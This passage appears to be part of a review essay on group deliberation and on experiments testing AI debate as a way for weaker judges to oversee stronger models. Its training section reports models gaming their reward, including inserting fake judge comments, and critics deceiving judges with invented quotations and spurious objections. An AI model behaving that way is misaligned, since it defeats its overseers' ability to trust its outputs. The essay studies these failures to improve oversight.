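They also had students solve the original puzzle alone and then in groups of three to five. Alone, 22% were right. Eleven of the 22 groups contained someone who was right, and all eleven adopted that person's answer. Three more groups found the answer although all their members had started out wrong. With 14 of 22 right, the groups did better than their average member and even their best member, who was right in only half the groups. In five groups, one person persuaded colleagues who had all agreed on a different answer. In four of the eleven groups that started with a correct member, the most confident member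 was wrong. When the students later worked alone on two new versions of the puzzle, 39% solved both, which suggests that many had learned the reasoning as well as the answer.

Trouche and colleagues deliberately chose problems on which arguments were most likely to matter, and they cite studies in which confidence mattered more. Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997) gave pairs of people easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs whose more confident partner was right adopted that partner's answer, but so did 7 of the 12 pairs whose more confident partner was wrong. Aramovich and Larson (2013) found that when only one group member had the right answer and was unsure of it, that person tended not to speak up. Trouche and colleagues reply that some of these people may have guessed correctly on a multiple-choice question and had no argument to offer. That is plausible, but people who understand the problem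 may also stay silent if they lack confidence, and then the group doesn't hear the better argument.

### Is discussion necessary?

Claidière, Trouche and Mercier found in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs* that the right answer to a reasoning problem spread through large groups when people could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show one another their answers. Most experiments on social influence gave participants no chance to discuss.

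However, people can learn the right answer without cooperating. In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?*, Maciejovsky and Budescu replaced discussion of the card task with competitive auctions. People learned as much from the auctions as from group discussion, and could apply what they learned to new problems. The researchers attribute this to pooled information and feedback about payoffs. Someone who loses money on a wrong answer has a reason to rethink it, even if nobody explains the mistake. Groups outside the laboratory seldom get such feedback before they must decide, so they depend more on explanation.

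Discussion also doesn't correct every kind of faulty reasoning. In *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso asked 239 Argentinian students to judge whether conclusions followed from their premises. Groups did better than individuals overall, but not significantly better at judging invalid arguments. For example, the argument "all roses are flowers and some flowers fade quickly, so some roses fade quickly" has a true conclusion but is invalid, because the flowers that fade quickly might all be tulips. Perhaps nobody checks the logic when everyone in the group believes the conclusion.

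### Different first answers

*The effect of diversity on group decision-making* (Karadzhov, Vlachos and Stafford, 2024) analysed 500 online discussions of the card task in groups of two to five. Participants scored a quarter of a point for each card they rightly turned over or left alone. The average score rose from 0.59 before discussion to 0.72 after, and 64% of groups improved. Among groups in which at least one person finished with the right answer, 44% had started with nobody who knew it, so these groups must have done more than copy their best member.

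Groups improved more when their members started with a greater variety of answers, whether or not one of those answers was right. Larger groups also improved more, but group size did not help predict improvement once the researchers accounted for the number of different answers. A group of three whose members disagree can start with more answers than a group of five who all choose A and 4.

Groups whose members asked more often for the reasons behind an answer also tended to discuss more solutions (a correlation of 0.41). The link was weaker for asking about a particular solution (0.26). Groups that discussed more solutions tended to improve more (0.28), and the number of solutions accounts for about 8% of the variation in improvement between groups.

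Karadzhov and colleagues point out that their study is observational. They didn't assign people to varied or uniform groups, so a group may consider more solutions because it is already making progress. Groups that start with low scores also have more room to improve, although leaving out the nine groups in which most members began with the right answer didn't change the results. Everyone saw the same four cards, so the diversity they measured is diversity of opinion.

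### Estimates without proof

For many factual questions, no one in the group can prove the answer. Mercier and Landemore, in *Reasoning Is for Arguing*, describe an experiment by Sniezek and Henry (1989), in which people estimated how many Americans die from various causes, first alone and then in groups of three. Nearly a third of the groups were more accurate than their best member, and the rest were more accurate than their average member. Many of the more accurate answers lay outside the range of the members' first estimates, so the groups could not have reached them by averaging. The groups whose members disagreed most at the start did best.

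In a study of 5,180 people, Navajas and colleagues (2018) found that the average of a few discussion groups' answers was closer to the truth than the average of many individual answers (*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*).

The average answer from a few discussion groups can be more accurate than the average of thousands of individual guesses, because averaging removes only the errors that differ from person to person. Suppose a tower is 300 metres tall and people guess 240 on average. The average will stay about 60 metres too low however many people guess. Now suppose groups of five discuss the question, and their answers average 280 with a standard deviation of 40. The average of four such groups has a typical error of √(20² + (40/√4)²), or about 28 metres. Twenty people in four groups are then more accurate than any number of people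 guessing alone. Averaging the groups' answers still cancels some of the errors that remain after discussion, because the groups do not talk to one another.

### When chat helped and when it hurt

In *Getting it right*, Burdea and Woon (2025) found that discussion before a vote can also make groups less accurate. They asked 250 students in Pittsburgh to judge 32 statements, half of them true, about politics and general knowledge. The students voted in groups of five, and each member earned a dollar if the majority was right. Some groups could exchange text messages for up to three minutes before voting. A statement counted as easy if more than 60% of people leaned towards the right answer beforehand, and as hard if fewer than 40% did.

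| Statements | Individual votes right, no chat | Individual votes right, after chat | Group decisions right, no chat | Group decisions right, after chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 77% | 81% | 92% | 83% |
| Medium | 52% | 57% | 52% | 56% |
| Hard | 33% | 44% | 22% | 44% |
| All | 52% | 60% | 53% | 60% |

Chat doubled the groups' accuracy on hard statements, though they were still wrong more often than right. On easy statements, chat lowered the groups' accuracy even though individual votes were right slightly more often.

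The jury theorem explains how both can happen. Five independent voters who are each correct 77% of the time produce a correct majority 92% of the time, which is what the groups achieved without chat. After chatting, the groups voted unanimously 65% to 70% of the time, compared with 15% to 20% without chat. A group whose members all vote alike is only about as accurate as one of its members, and accuracy after chat was similar for individuals (81%) and groups (83%). On hard statements, the same loss of independence helped. Five independent voters who are each correct 33% of the time produce a correct majority only 20% of the time, while a group whose members all vote alike would still be correct about 33% of the time.

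Burdea and Woon suggest another explanation, that talking led people to express doubts and made their decisions more like guesses. They acknowledge that this doesn't fit the results for statements of medium difficulty. They call the comparison by difficulty exploratory because they couldn't know in advance which statements their students would find hard.

The overall gain from 53% to 60% therefore depends on the mix of questions. With the medium statements excluded, chat would have lowered average accuracy if easy statements had outnumbered hard ones by more than about two and a half to one. A group rarely knows which kind of question it faces, since people who are wrong about a hard question may find it easy.

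Some of the chats also contained very little argument. One group discussed the statement that the number of unauthorised immigrants in the United States had risen since 2007. Four members said they thought it was true, which was the whole conversation, and the statement was false. On easy statements, about half of all messages contained the word "true" or "false" or an abbreviation of one. People wrote longer messages about harder statements and used more words such as "because" and "but". Unlike someone who has solved the card task, a student who knew the immigration figures could not prove them to the others in a chat.

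### Why like-minded groups become more extreme

Many discussions concern matters of degree, such as how much risk to take or how severely to punish someone. In Chicago Booth's *Polarization*, an extract from their book *Wiser*, Sunstein and Reid Hastie explain how psychologists discovered group polarisation in such discussions. In early experiments, Americans became more willing to take risks, such as changing jobs, after discussing them. Researchers thought that discussion made people bolder, until they found that Taiwanese groups, who had been cautious to begin with, became more cautious about many of the same questions. The best predictor of which way a group will move is the position of its median member before discussion. On a scale from zero to eight, a group with a median of six will usually settle on seven, and a group with a median of three will usually settle on two.

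One explanation is that the members hear mostly arguments for one side. Suppose five managers are considering a new factory. Each knows three arguments for building it that nobody else knows, and they all know the same single argument against. Before the meeting, each manager has three arguments for and one against. Afterwards, each has fifteen for and one against, and is far more enthusiastic. If they had all known the same three arguments for building it, the discussion would have given them no new arguments.

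Becoming more extreme in this way can be reasonable, since several independent reasons for a claim justify more confidence than one. The managers go wrong only if their fifteen arguments are a biased sample, for example because people who like the idea of a factory haven't looked for reasons against it.

The other main explanation is that people compare themselves with others. They want their group to think well of them, so when they learn where the others stand, they move towards the dominant position. Someone who thought she was unusually bold may discover that everybody is just as bold, and take a stronger position to stay ahead. On this account, people could shift after learning one another's positions, without hearing any arguments. Sunstein and Hastie add that agreement makes people more confident, and that confident people tend to take more extreme positions. The students in Zurich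 who saw other people's estimates also became more confident, without hearing any reasons.

### Damages and divided cities

Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) studied mock juries that set punitive damages, which are payments meant to punish a defendant. The juries tended to award far more than their median member had favoured before the discussion. But there is no correct amount of punishment to compare the awards with, so the experiment cannot show whether the juries became too harsh or their members had been too lenient at first.

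Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) recruited residents of two Colorado cities, Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative, and checked that participants shared their city's leaning. People from the same city met in groups, usually of six, to discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Each group tried to agree on a position, and participants recorded their own opinions anonymously before and after the discussion.

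The Boulder groups became more liberal on all three issues and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. Members of each group also agreed more with one another afterwards, and the two cities' opinions, which had overlapped considerably, moved further apart. Opinions given anonymously shifted too, so people weren't merely changing what they said in front of the group.

These political questions had no agreed answers, so the groups couldn't be scored for accuracy. Since the two cities moved in opposite directions, at most one can have moved towards the truth on any issue. The study also didn't include mixed groups, so it can't show how the same people's views would have changed after talking to residents of the other city.

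Groups polarise even on some questions that have a right answer. Chicago Booth gives the example of people who underestimate how long a task will take, and who underestimate it even more when they are in a group. Close-knit investment clubs lose money, while clubs whose members treat one another as colleagues rather than friends do much better. The clubs' financial results can be measured, but people who form clubs with friends may differ in other ways from those who join to invest.

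### Mixed groups in public forums

Organisers of deliberative polls try to avoid the conditions in Colorado. They bring together citizens with varied opinions, give them balanced briefing material, and have them discuss an issue in small groups with a moderator. Participants also agree on questions to put to experts or politicians. The organisers survey participants before and after the process.

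According to Mercier and Landemore, groups in these polls often don't polarise, and in some, members' opinions move closer together. Laboratory groups that start out divided show the same tendency. In a Danish study by Hansen, participants mainly learned facts that supported their own side when they discussed a political issue with family and friends. At the deliberative weekend, where they talked with people who held other opinions, they learned more of the facts that supported the other side.

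The briefing material could explain some of the change in opinion. In some polls, researchers gave a comparison group the same information but no discussion, and its opinions changed much less or not at all. This suggests that discussion matters, but people who expect to defend their views in public may also read their briefings more carefully.

Not every forum changes minds. Myers and Mendelberg (2013), in *Political Deliberation*, cite Gilens's view that the opinion changes in deliberative polls are not large for such an intense experience. They also cite a study in which discussing gay rights hardly changed attitudes. A change of opinion is not necessarily an improvement, since manipulation and prejudice can also cause one. People may also learn a great deal and conclude that their original opinion was right.

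As in Colorado, public forums usually have no correct answer to score against. Mercier and Landemore therefore rely on observers, including experts, who generally judge that participants end up better informed and reach convincing conclusions. This is weaker evidence than a count of right answers, because observers may be impressed by a civil discussion or by conclusions they already share. Myers and Mendelberg recommend judging a group by how it reached its opinion, for example whether everyone had a fair chance to speak, rather than by how much opinions changed. A fair discussion is valuable for its own sake, but it can still lead well-meaning people to a wrong conclusion.

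Real juries pose the same difficulty, since nobody knows reliably which defendants were guilty. Even if researchers know how a jury first voted, they can't tell whether the majority prevailed because it was right or because it was larger. Experiments with known answers show that both happen. In Stasser and Titus's study, the candidate with the most initial supporters usually won, whether or not that candidate was the best. In the puzzle about Linda, one person who was right sometimes persuaded everyone else. A jury is more like the Linda groups if a juror can point to a clear contradiction in the evidence, and more like Stasser and Titus's groups if the verdict depends on whom the jurors believe.

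### Can one mechanism explain both?

Mercier and Sperber's argumentative theory offers a single explanation for why groups solve the card task and why like-minded groups polarise. They propose that reasoning evolved for arguing rather than for thinking alone. People need to persuade others, so they easily find arguments for their own side. They also need to avoid being misled, so they examine other people's arguments more strictly. In an interview with ProSocial World (2018), Mercier and Sperber described the way people produce reasons as "biased and lazy" and the way they evaluate other people's reasons as much more objective and demanding.

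When people disagree, each side looks for its own best arguments and for flaws in the other's. This divides the work and lets the members' biases check one another. When everybody agrees, each member still produces arguments for the shared view, but nobody has a motive to look for flaws, so opinions harden. Mercier therefore argues that more conflict between opinions leads to better results. *Reasoning and Argumentation*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, adds that members should have common incentives, so that they argue to find the answer and not just to win.

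Several of the experiments fit this account well. In those by Trouche and colleagues, people who were wrong often accepted sound arguments, and people who were right rejected unsound ones. Hansen's participants learned different facts depending on whether they talked to people who agreed with them. In the pilot experiment, groups that began divided did better than unanimous ones. This also fits the account, though the support is weak for cases where nobody started out right.

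Other results are harder to explain. According to the theory, bias mainly affects the arguments people produce. But in Faulmüller and colleagues' experiment, most people who had already chosen the wrong candidate for a professorship kept their choice after merely reading the remaining facts, so their evaluation was biased too. This may not have happened with the Linda puzzle because a single argument settles it, whereas people can weigh a candidate's merits differently. Even in that puzzle, about 60% of people who read one sound argument kept their wrong answer.

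A group whose members all start with the same wrong answer can still find the right one, as three of Trouche and colleagues' groups did. If people only defended what they already believed, no one in those groups would have looked for another answer. Perhaps having to explain the answer aloud made someone notice that it didn't work.

Groups can also polarise because members want to fit in or grow more confident when others agree with them, and neither requires an exchange of arguments. Mercier and Landemore accept this limit and present their theory as an account of reasoning, not of everything that happens in groups. So it explains why a group's arguments are one-sided, but only part of why the group polarises. The experiments also don't establish why reasoning evolved. People could be better at judging other people's arguments than at criticising their own for a reason other than the one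 the theory proposes.

Mercier and Landemore count a discussion as deliberation only if people express different opinions and genuinely consider the arguments for them. By this definition, the four students who each said "true" were not deliberating, and neither were the groups in Colorado to the extent that their members agreed. The distinction is useful, but it can make the theory hard to refute if researchers decide whether a group deliberated only after seeing whether it succeeded. They can avoid this by measuring disagreement before the discussion starts, as Karadzhov and colleagues did by counting first answers.

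Mercier and Landemore suggest that groups use the same measure by taking a vote before they talk. If everyone agrees, they say, the group can either skip the discussion, which saves time and reduces the risk of polarisation, or appoint a devil's advocate. Skipping the discussion makes sense if the members have the same evidence, but it would leave the A/B group with its mistake, which the members can find only by talking.

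## Experiments: one judge after an AI debate

In the puzzle about Linda, a single sound argument changed many listeners' minds, and an unsound one almost never did. A judge of an AI debate is in a similar position to those listeners, except that one of the two speakers is usually arguing for a false answer and trying just as hard to win. To test such judges, researchers choose questions whose answers they know, have two AI systems argue, and count how often the judge picks the right answer. The results depend heavily on what the judge can see for herself and on what the researchers compare the debate with.

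### Evidence the judge cannot see

Most of the early experiments used questions about long passages. In many of them, the debaters could read the passage and quote from it, but the judge could not read it. Researchers use this set-up, called information asymmetry, to imitate the gap in knowledge between an advanced AI system and the person supervising it.

Parrish and colleagues published two papers on short debates in 2022. Michael and colleagues followed with *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), and Khan and colleagues with *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to mathematics, programming and logic, where the judge could see the whole problem.

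| Study | Debaters | Judge's access to the evidence | Effect of debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish, 2022 | People, for one or two turns | Limited | No significant gain |
| Michael, 2023 | People or GPT-4 | Could not read the passage | Gain with skilled people, none with GPT-4 |
| Khan, 2024 | LLMs | Could not read the passage | Gain over consultancy, smaller if the judge could read the passage |
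| Kenton, 2024 | LLMs, with a weaker LLM as judge | Saw the whole problem | Gain over a consultant told which answer to defend, mixed results compared with the judge answering alone |

Debate helped most clearly when it gave the judge evidence she lacked. For example, a judge might have to decide why a captain turned his ship around in a story she hasn't read. One debater says he feared a storm, and the other quotes a line in which he learns that his daughter is ill. The judge now knows something she could not have worked out, like a member of the A/B group when a colleague finally mentions a merit of A. If she could read the story herself, the quotation would only save her the time needed to find the line.

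Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) conclude in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that some of the early gains came from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking. This matters because people who review an AI system's work often have all of it already. For example, a reviewer may have the entire code of a computer program and still be unable to tell whether it works.

Consultancy can also be too easy for debate to beat. In the early experiments, researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would be right 50% of the time. Khan and colleagues found that judges agreed more often with more capable consultants, and so became less accurate.

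In 2024 Fabien Roger proposed a harder comparison called open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend. If it chooses correctly 75% of the time, a judge who always believes it is also right 75% of the time, so a debate is useful only if the judge does better than that. When Kenton's team made this kind of comparison that year, debate had no consistent advantage. Judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy if the AI system had chosen a wrong answer, but less accurate if it had chosen the right one.

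### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues tested debate with judges that could see the whole problem. One AI system, the proposer, solves a problem and argues for its solution. A second, the critic, says whether it agrees and why, and a weaker model then judges whether the solution is right. Because the critic is free to agree, neither side has to defend an answer it would reject. Under open consultancy, the judge sees only the proposer's argument.

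The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. A computer can check both kinds of answer, so the researchers knew which verdicts were right.

They scored the judges by macro-F1 instead of simple accuracy, because a judge who approves everything can have high accuracy. If 75 of 100 solutions are right, such a judge is 75% accurate but never catches a wrong one. Macro-F1 averages one score for recognising right solutions and another for recognising wrong ones. Each score is 2h/(2h + m), where h is the number of solutions of that kind that the judge recognised and m is the judge's total number of mistakes. The judge who approves everything gets 150/175, or 0.86, for right solutions and 0 for wrong ones, which averages 0.43.

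The table gives the gain from debate in hundredths of this score. The last two columns show how often judges that reached a correct verdict had worked through the problem themselves. For the programming tasks, these rates come from samples of the transcripts.

| Tasks | Debater | Judge | Gain over consultancy | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
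| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99% | 98% |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

Where debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions. The share of wrong solutions they approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right solutions they rejected hardly changed. A second consultant did not have the same effect on the programming tasks, so the benefit came from the criticism, not just the extra computation.

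Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge that sees only the problem and the solution. In the last two pairings in the table, the critic had almost no such advantage. It isn't enough for checking to be easier than solving. In all five pairings, the stronger model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, including the two in which debate didn't help.

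The judge must also check what the critic says instead of summarising it. Suppose a critic says that a program for sorting names crashes if the list is empty. The judge can find out whether this is true, whatever the critic's motives, by tracing the program with an empty list. If it only notes the objection, it has just gained another opinion. The two judges that checked less once a critic had spoken were also the two that gained nothing from debate.

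Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. Both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in the other two, so the experiment cannot show whether either condition would be enough alone. The successful pairings were also the most capable, and they included both pairings tested on the puzzles, so general ability or the type of task could explain part of the difference.

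In the three successful pairings, the judge's score ended up within three hundredths of the critic's own, so accepting the critic's opinion without a judge would have worked about as well. This simpler procedure works only with a critic that has no reason to mislead, and nobody had trained these critics to win.

Removing the rebuttals had no measurable effect. In the successful pairings, judges who read only the opening statements agreed with those who read the whole debate on 94% to 99% of verdicts. One independent critique may therefore be enough for a single verdict. But one counterexample can settle problems of the kind tested here. In the theoretical debate about counting primes, the challenger needed several rounds to reach the false number, and this experiment didn't test arguments of that kind.

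### Judges who already have an opinion

The judges in that experiment were AI models. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested human judges, who bring their own beliefs to a debate, on factual claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many people have strong views. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics. In one condition, two copies of GPT-4o argued for and against a claim over three rounds, and the judge could ask questions. In the other, a single AI consultant defended a position that was right half the time. The AI systems had reference sources for each claim, so they could again supply evidence the judge lacked.

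| Judges | Right before debate | Right after debate | Right before consultancy | Right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64% | 71% | 63% | 56% |
| Sceptical views | 62% | 69% | 59% | 64% |
| All | 63% | 70% | 61% | 60% |

People with mainstream views and sceptics were about equally accurate at the start. Someone who rightly believes that masks help may still not know how well a homemade mask works compared with a surgical one. Both groups improved by about seven percentage points after a debate. Among people with mainstream views, final accuracy was 15 points higher after a debate than after a consultancy. Among sceptics, it was about 5 points higher, a difference that was not statistically significant. The published version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds claims about climate change and reports an overall advantage for debate of 4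 to 10 points.

Debate did better than consultancy largely because consultants who argued for false answers misled judges. When such a consultant faced a judge who had started out right, the judge ended up wrong about half the time. Judges with mainstream views went from right to wrong in 23% of all consultancy sessions, compared with 9% of debates. Judges were overconfident in both conditions, but less so after a debate.

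In the consultancy sessions, judges finished with the right answer 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 37% of the time when it was wrong. If the consultant had been right more than about 70% of the time, and judges had responded to it in the same way, they would have been more accurate with consultancy than with debate.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people in that position. They told participants that an AI system was usually but not always correct, and it was right on three out of four questions. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes, so a judge who expects the system to be right may look for reasons to agree with it.

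In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. They gave a first answer, discussed the question with a language model, then answered again. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers. The arguments included no rebuttals, so this was less than a full debate.

People were right 55% of the time before they consulted the model and 71% afterwards. But they would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted the answer the model gave when asked directly. Those who read both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who didn't, but the difference was not statistically significant.

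Reading both arguments made people less inclined to follow the model. The average change in confidence would take someone from 50% to 74% sure of the model's answer, compared with 83% for people who hadn't read the arguments. Those who read them were also more accurate when the model was wrong, although Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis in advance. Kenton's team had found the same pattern in 2024, and Elasky and colleagues also found that a critic helped mainly with wrong answers. Opposing arguments may be worth having even if they don't raise overall accuracy, provided that approving a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

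Some people resisted a wrong answer by questioning the model until it contradicted itself. This method would not work against a system that is consistently wrong or good at deceiving. In 72 conversations, people ended up with the right answer even though the model had been wrong when asked directly. In 20 of these, the model gave the right answer during the conversation.

More time and better tools did not solve this problem. In a second experiment, 106 freelancers each considered 48 questions, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and spent about twenty minutes per question researching it online. Half of them also received a list of points to check, which GPT-4 had written. Participants were right 73% of the time with the list and 74% without it, while GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. After their research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. They may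 have discounted facts that contradicted their first choice, a habit that Faulmüller and colleagues found in group members.

### Rhetoric and speaking order

A judge without strong opinions may still respond to how a debater argues. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* measured this with 369 people, who each judged one debate about a detective story. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Only the debaters had read the story, and they were told not to invent facts.

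In most of the debates, one side made its argument longer, used technical jargon, committed logical fallacies, or tried to exploit anchoring, people's tendency to rely too much on what they hear first. The researchers used each of these rhetorical techniques to argue for the true accusation in some debates and the false one in others. On average, the techniques shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), enough to raise a side's win rate from 50% to about 59%.

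The estimates for the individual techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant alone. The evidence therefore shows that the techniques worked as a group, but not which ones worked.

The result is hard to apply to debate in general because of how the researchers selected the manipulated debates. They first tested each one on six AI models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. Otherwise, they wrote a new version. The 8.6 points therefore reflect rhetoric that had already worked on an AI judge. This selection still resembles training a debater to win, which also keeps whatever works and discards the rest.

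The other, more serious feature is that when the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to add a technique, they left the opponent's speeches unchanged. The opponent could not point out the fallacy or say that the extra length added nothing, although debate relies on such replies. The experiment shows that judges are vulnerable to rhetoric that nobody exposes, but not how much an alert opponent would protect them.

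People who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it less often than others (48% against 63%). Noticing the technique may have protected them. However, they answered the question about bias after giving their verdicts, so some may have called a side manipulative because they had already rejected it.

Judges were right 63% of the time if the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% of the time if it spoke second. About half the judges saw each order, so overall they identified the culprit only slightly more often than they would have by guessing. But the experiment used only four stories, and each always had the same speaking order, so the two stories in which the true accusation came first may also have been easier to solve.

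In an earlier experiment, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*) had four models debate 145 questions of opinion, mostly moral dilemmas, with a weaker model as judge. When the debaters took turns, the judge favoured the second speaker in nearly every pairing of models. The second speaker could answer the latest argument and also gave the last speech, to which the first speaker could not reply. Organisers can remove this advantage by having both sides write each speech at the same time, and can then also swap the order in which the judge reads the speeches.

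Carro and colleagues also found that the judge chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whichever models were arguing. They suggest that the judge's prior beliefs strongly influenced its decisions. One position may also have been easier to defend, and since the questions had no right answers, the experiment can't show whether the judge's consistency was a fault. The team's 2026 study addresses the influence of prior beliefs more directly by giving the judges on a panel opposing beliefs.

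### Debate as a training signal

All the experiments so far in this section tested finished AI systems. Debate was meant for training, where a system has thousands of chances to discover what a judge rewards. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested debate during training. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is training in which an AI judge sets the reward. Reward hacking means learning to earn a high reward without doing the task well, and judge hacking is one form of it when a judge sets the reward.

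The researchers trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In the baseline, the system wrote a solution and earned more reward the more often the judge accepted it. In the debate version, the same system also played a critic, which wrote a short critique of the solution before the judge decided. The critic's reward rose as the solver's fell. The judge stayed fixed during training. For comparison, they also trained a system with rewards based on the correct final answers, which the judge didn't have.

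At its best, the baseline system solved 72.6% of new problems, the system trained by debate solved 74.7%, and the one trained on correct answers solved 77.3%. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on correct answers (2.1 of 4.7 points). The system trained by debate also outperformed its judge, which could solve only about 67% of the problems.

The difference after the peak may matter more than these two points. As training continued, the baseline system earned ever higher rewards while solving fewer problems. It learned to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge, and by 60% of the way through training, it did so in almost every solution. The judge's own explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With debate, the judge's verdicts remained about as reliable as before, and the system's accuracy stayed near its peak. On a task without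 known answers, developers couldn't see the peak and stop training there, so they would need a method that remains stable.

Some of this stability could be due to slower learning. Kenton and colleagues used a learning rate four times lower for debate, and only half of the training examples taught the system to write solutions. A system that learns more slowly may take longer to find the judge's weaknesses. Slower learning can't easily explain debate's higher peak, though, and the solutions written late in debate training didn't contain the imitation comments.

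The critic also learned to hack the judge. In early trials without a word limit, its critiques grew longer, and it won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players. They also describe a parallel study by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the solver became more accurate but the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections.

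After training, instructions made little difference to the critic's behaviour. When its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and criticise only real flaws, the critic often conceded at first. After training it rarely did, and it raised the same petty objections to the wording of problems as when it was told to attack. The same training pressure could also favour accuracy. When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, training overrode the instruction, and the solver's accuracy reached a similar peak. In the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, a critic could be useful because it was free to agree, but a critic trained to win may stop agreeing.

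Rebuttals helped when the judge was weaker. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before it answered and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. The critic then invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply made the judge's verdicts more reliable and the solver more accurate, although the solver's replies also relied on bold type, capital letters and accusations. In preliminary tests with the ordinary judge, replies had not helped, which agrees with what Elasky and colleagues found. A judge may need the solver's reply only when it cannot check the critique itself.

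Incentives were only part of the critic's difficulties. It learned to classify solutions accurately when Kenton and colleagues rewarded it for doing so, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too hard to change or too erratic for the critic to learn from.

The task may also have made judging harder than it has to be in a debate. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, not whether the reasoning was sound. Even if the critic showed that a step was wrong, the answer could still be correct, and the judge might have to solve the problem to find out. By contrast, one false number is enough to decide the debate about counting primes.

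## Experiments: panels of human and AI judges

Carro and colleagues (2026) tested the theoretical case for diverse juries on actual AI debates, with 507 people and more than 75,000 judgments by LLMs. They recorded each judge's answer before and after the debate, so the study also shows how much a judge gains from a debate alone.

### People judging alone

The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten technologies and discoveries such as supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and images of black holes. Each false statement fits a broader false belief. For example, someone who thinks nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably accept the false statement that the United States only funded research into supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. In fact, it banned them. No outside expert checked the statements.

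Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair over three rounds of short speeches, writing each round's speeches at the same time. The debaters had no documents that the judges couldn't see. Participants first reported their broader belief and chose between the two specific statements. Next, they read a debate or questioned a single AI consultant, and chose again. Some then discussed the question in a chat room and answered a third time.

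| Condition | Right at first | Right after debate or consultancy | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

In the second condition, debate corrected 19 of 92 people and misled 4, a statistically significant improvement. Consultancy corrected 16 of 80 people and misled 18. But it raised people's average confidence more, from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, compared with 58 to 68 after a debate.

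The gain of 16 points probably overstates the effect of a debate. People in that condition started out less accurate than a coin toss. They ended up only nine points more accurate than the people who had talked to a consultant, and a gap of that size could easily arise by chance in groups this small. The two groups that went on to a discussion had also read a debate first. Across all three groups that read a debate, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%, so ten points is a safer estimate.

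Debate mostly helped people whose broader belief was false. In the second condition, their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, so they were still wrong more often than right. The accuracy of people with a true broader belief rose from 62% to 70%. Neither change was significant on its own.

The third condition tested whether a debate also improves answers to related questions. For example, someone might read the debate about the ban on supersonic flights and then answer a question about the crash of a supersonic airliner. Accuracy was 58.4%, which was not significantly better than guessing. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carries over, because accuracy was almost the same as in the second condition. But the confidence interval for the difference between the two conditions runs from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so it includes both full transfer and none.

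### What voting and discussion added

Carro and colleagues tested voting without assembling new panels. They sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and calculated how each group would have voted. A simple majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the voter's stated confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. The researchers report these gains as the largest of any panel method.

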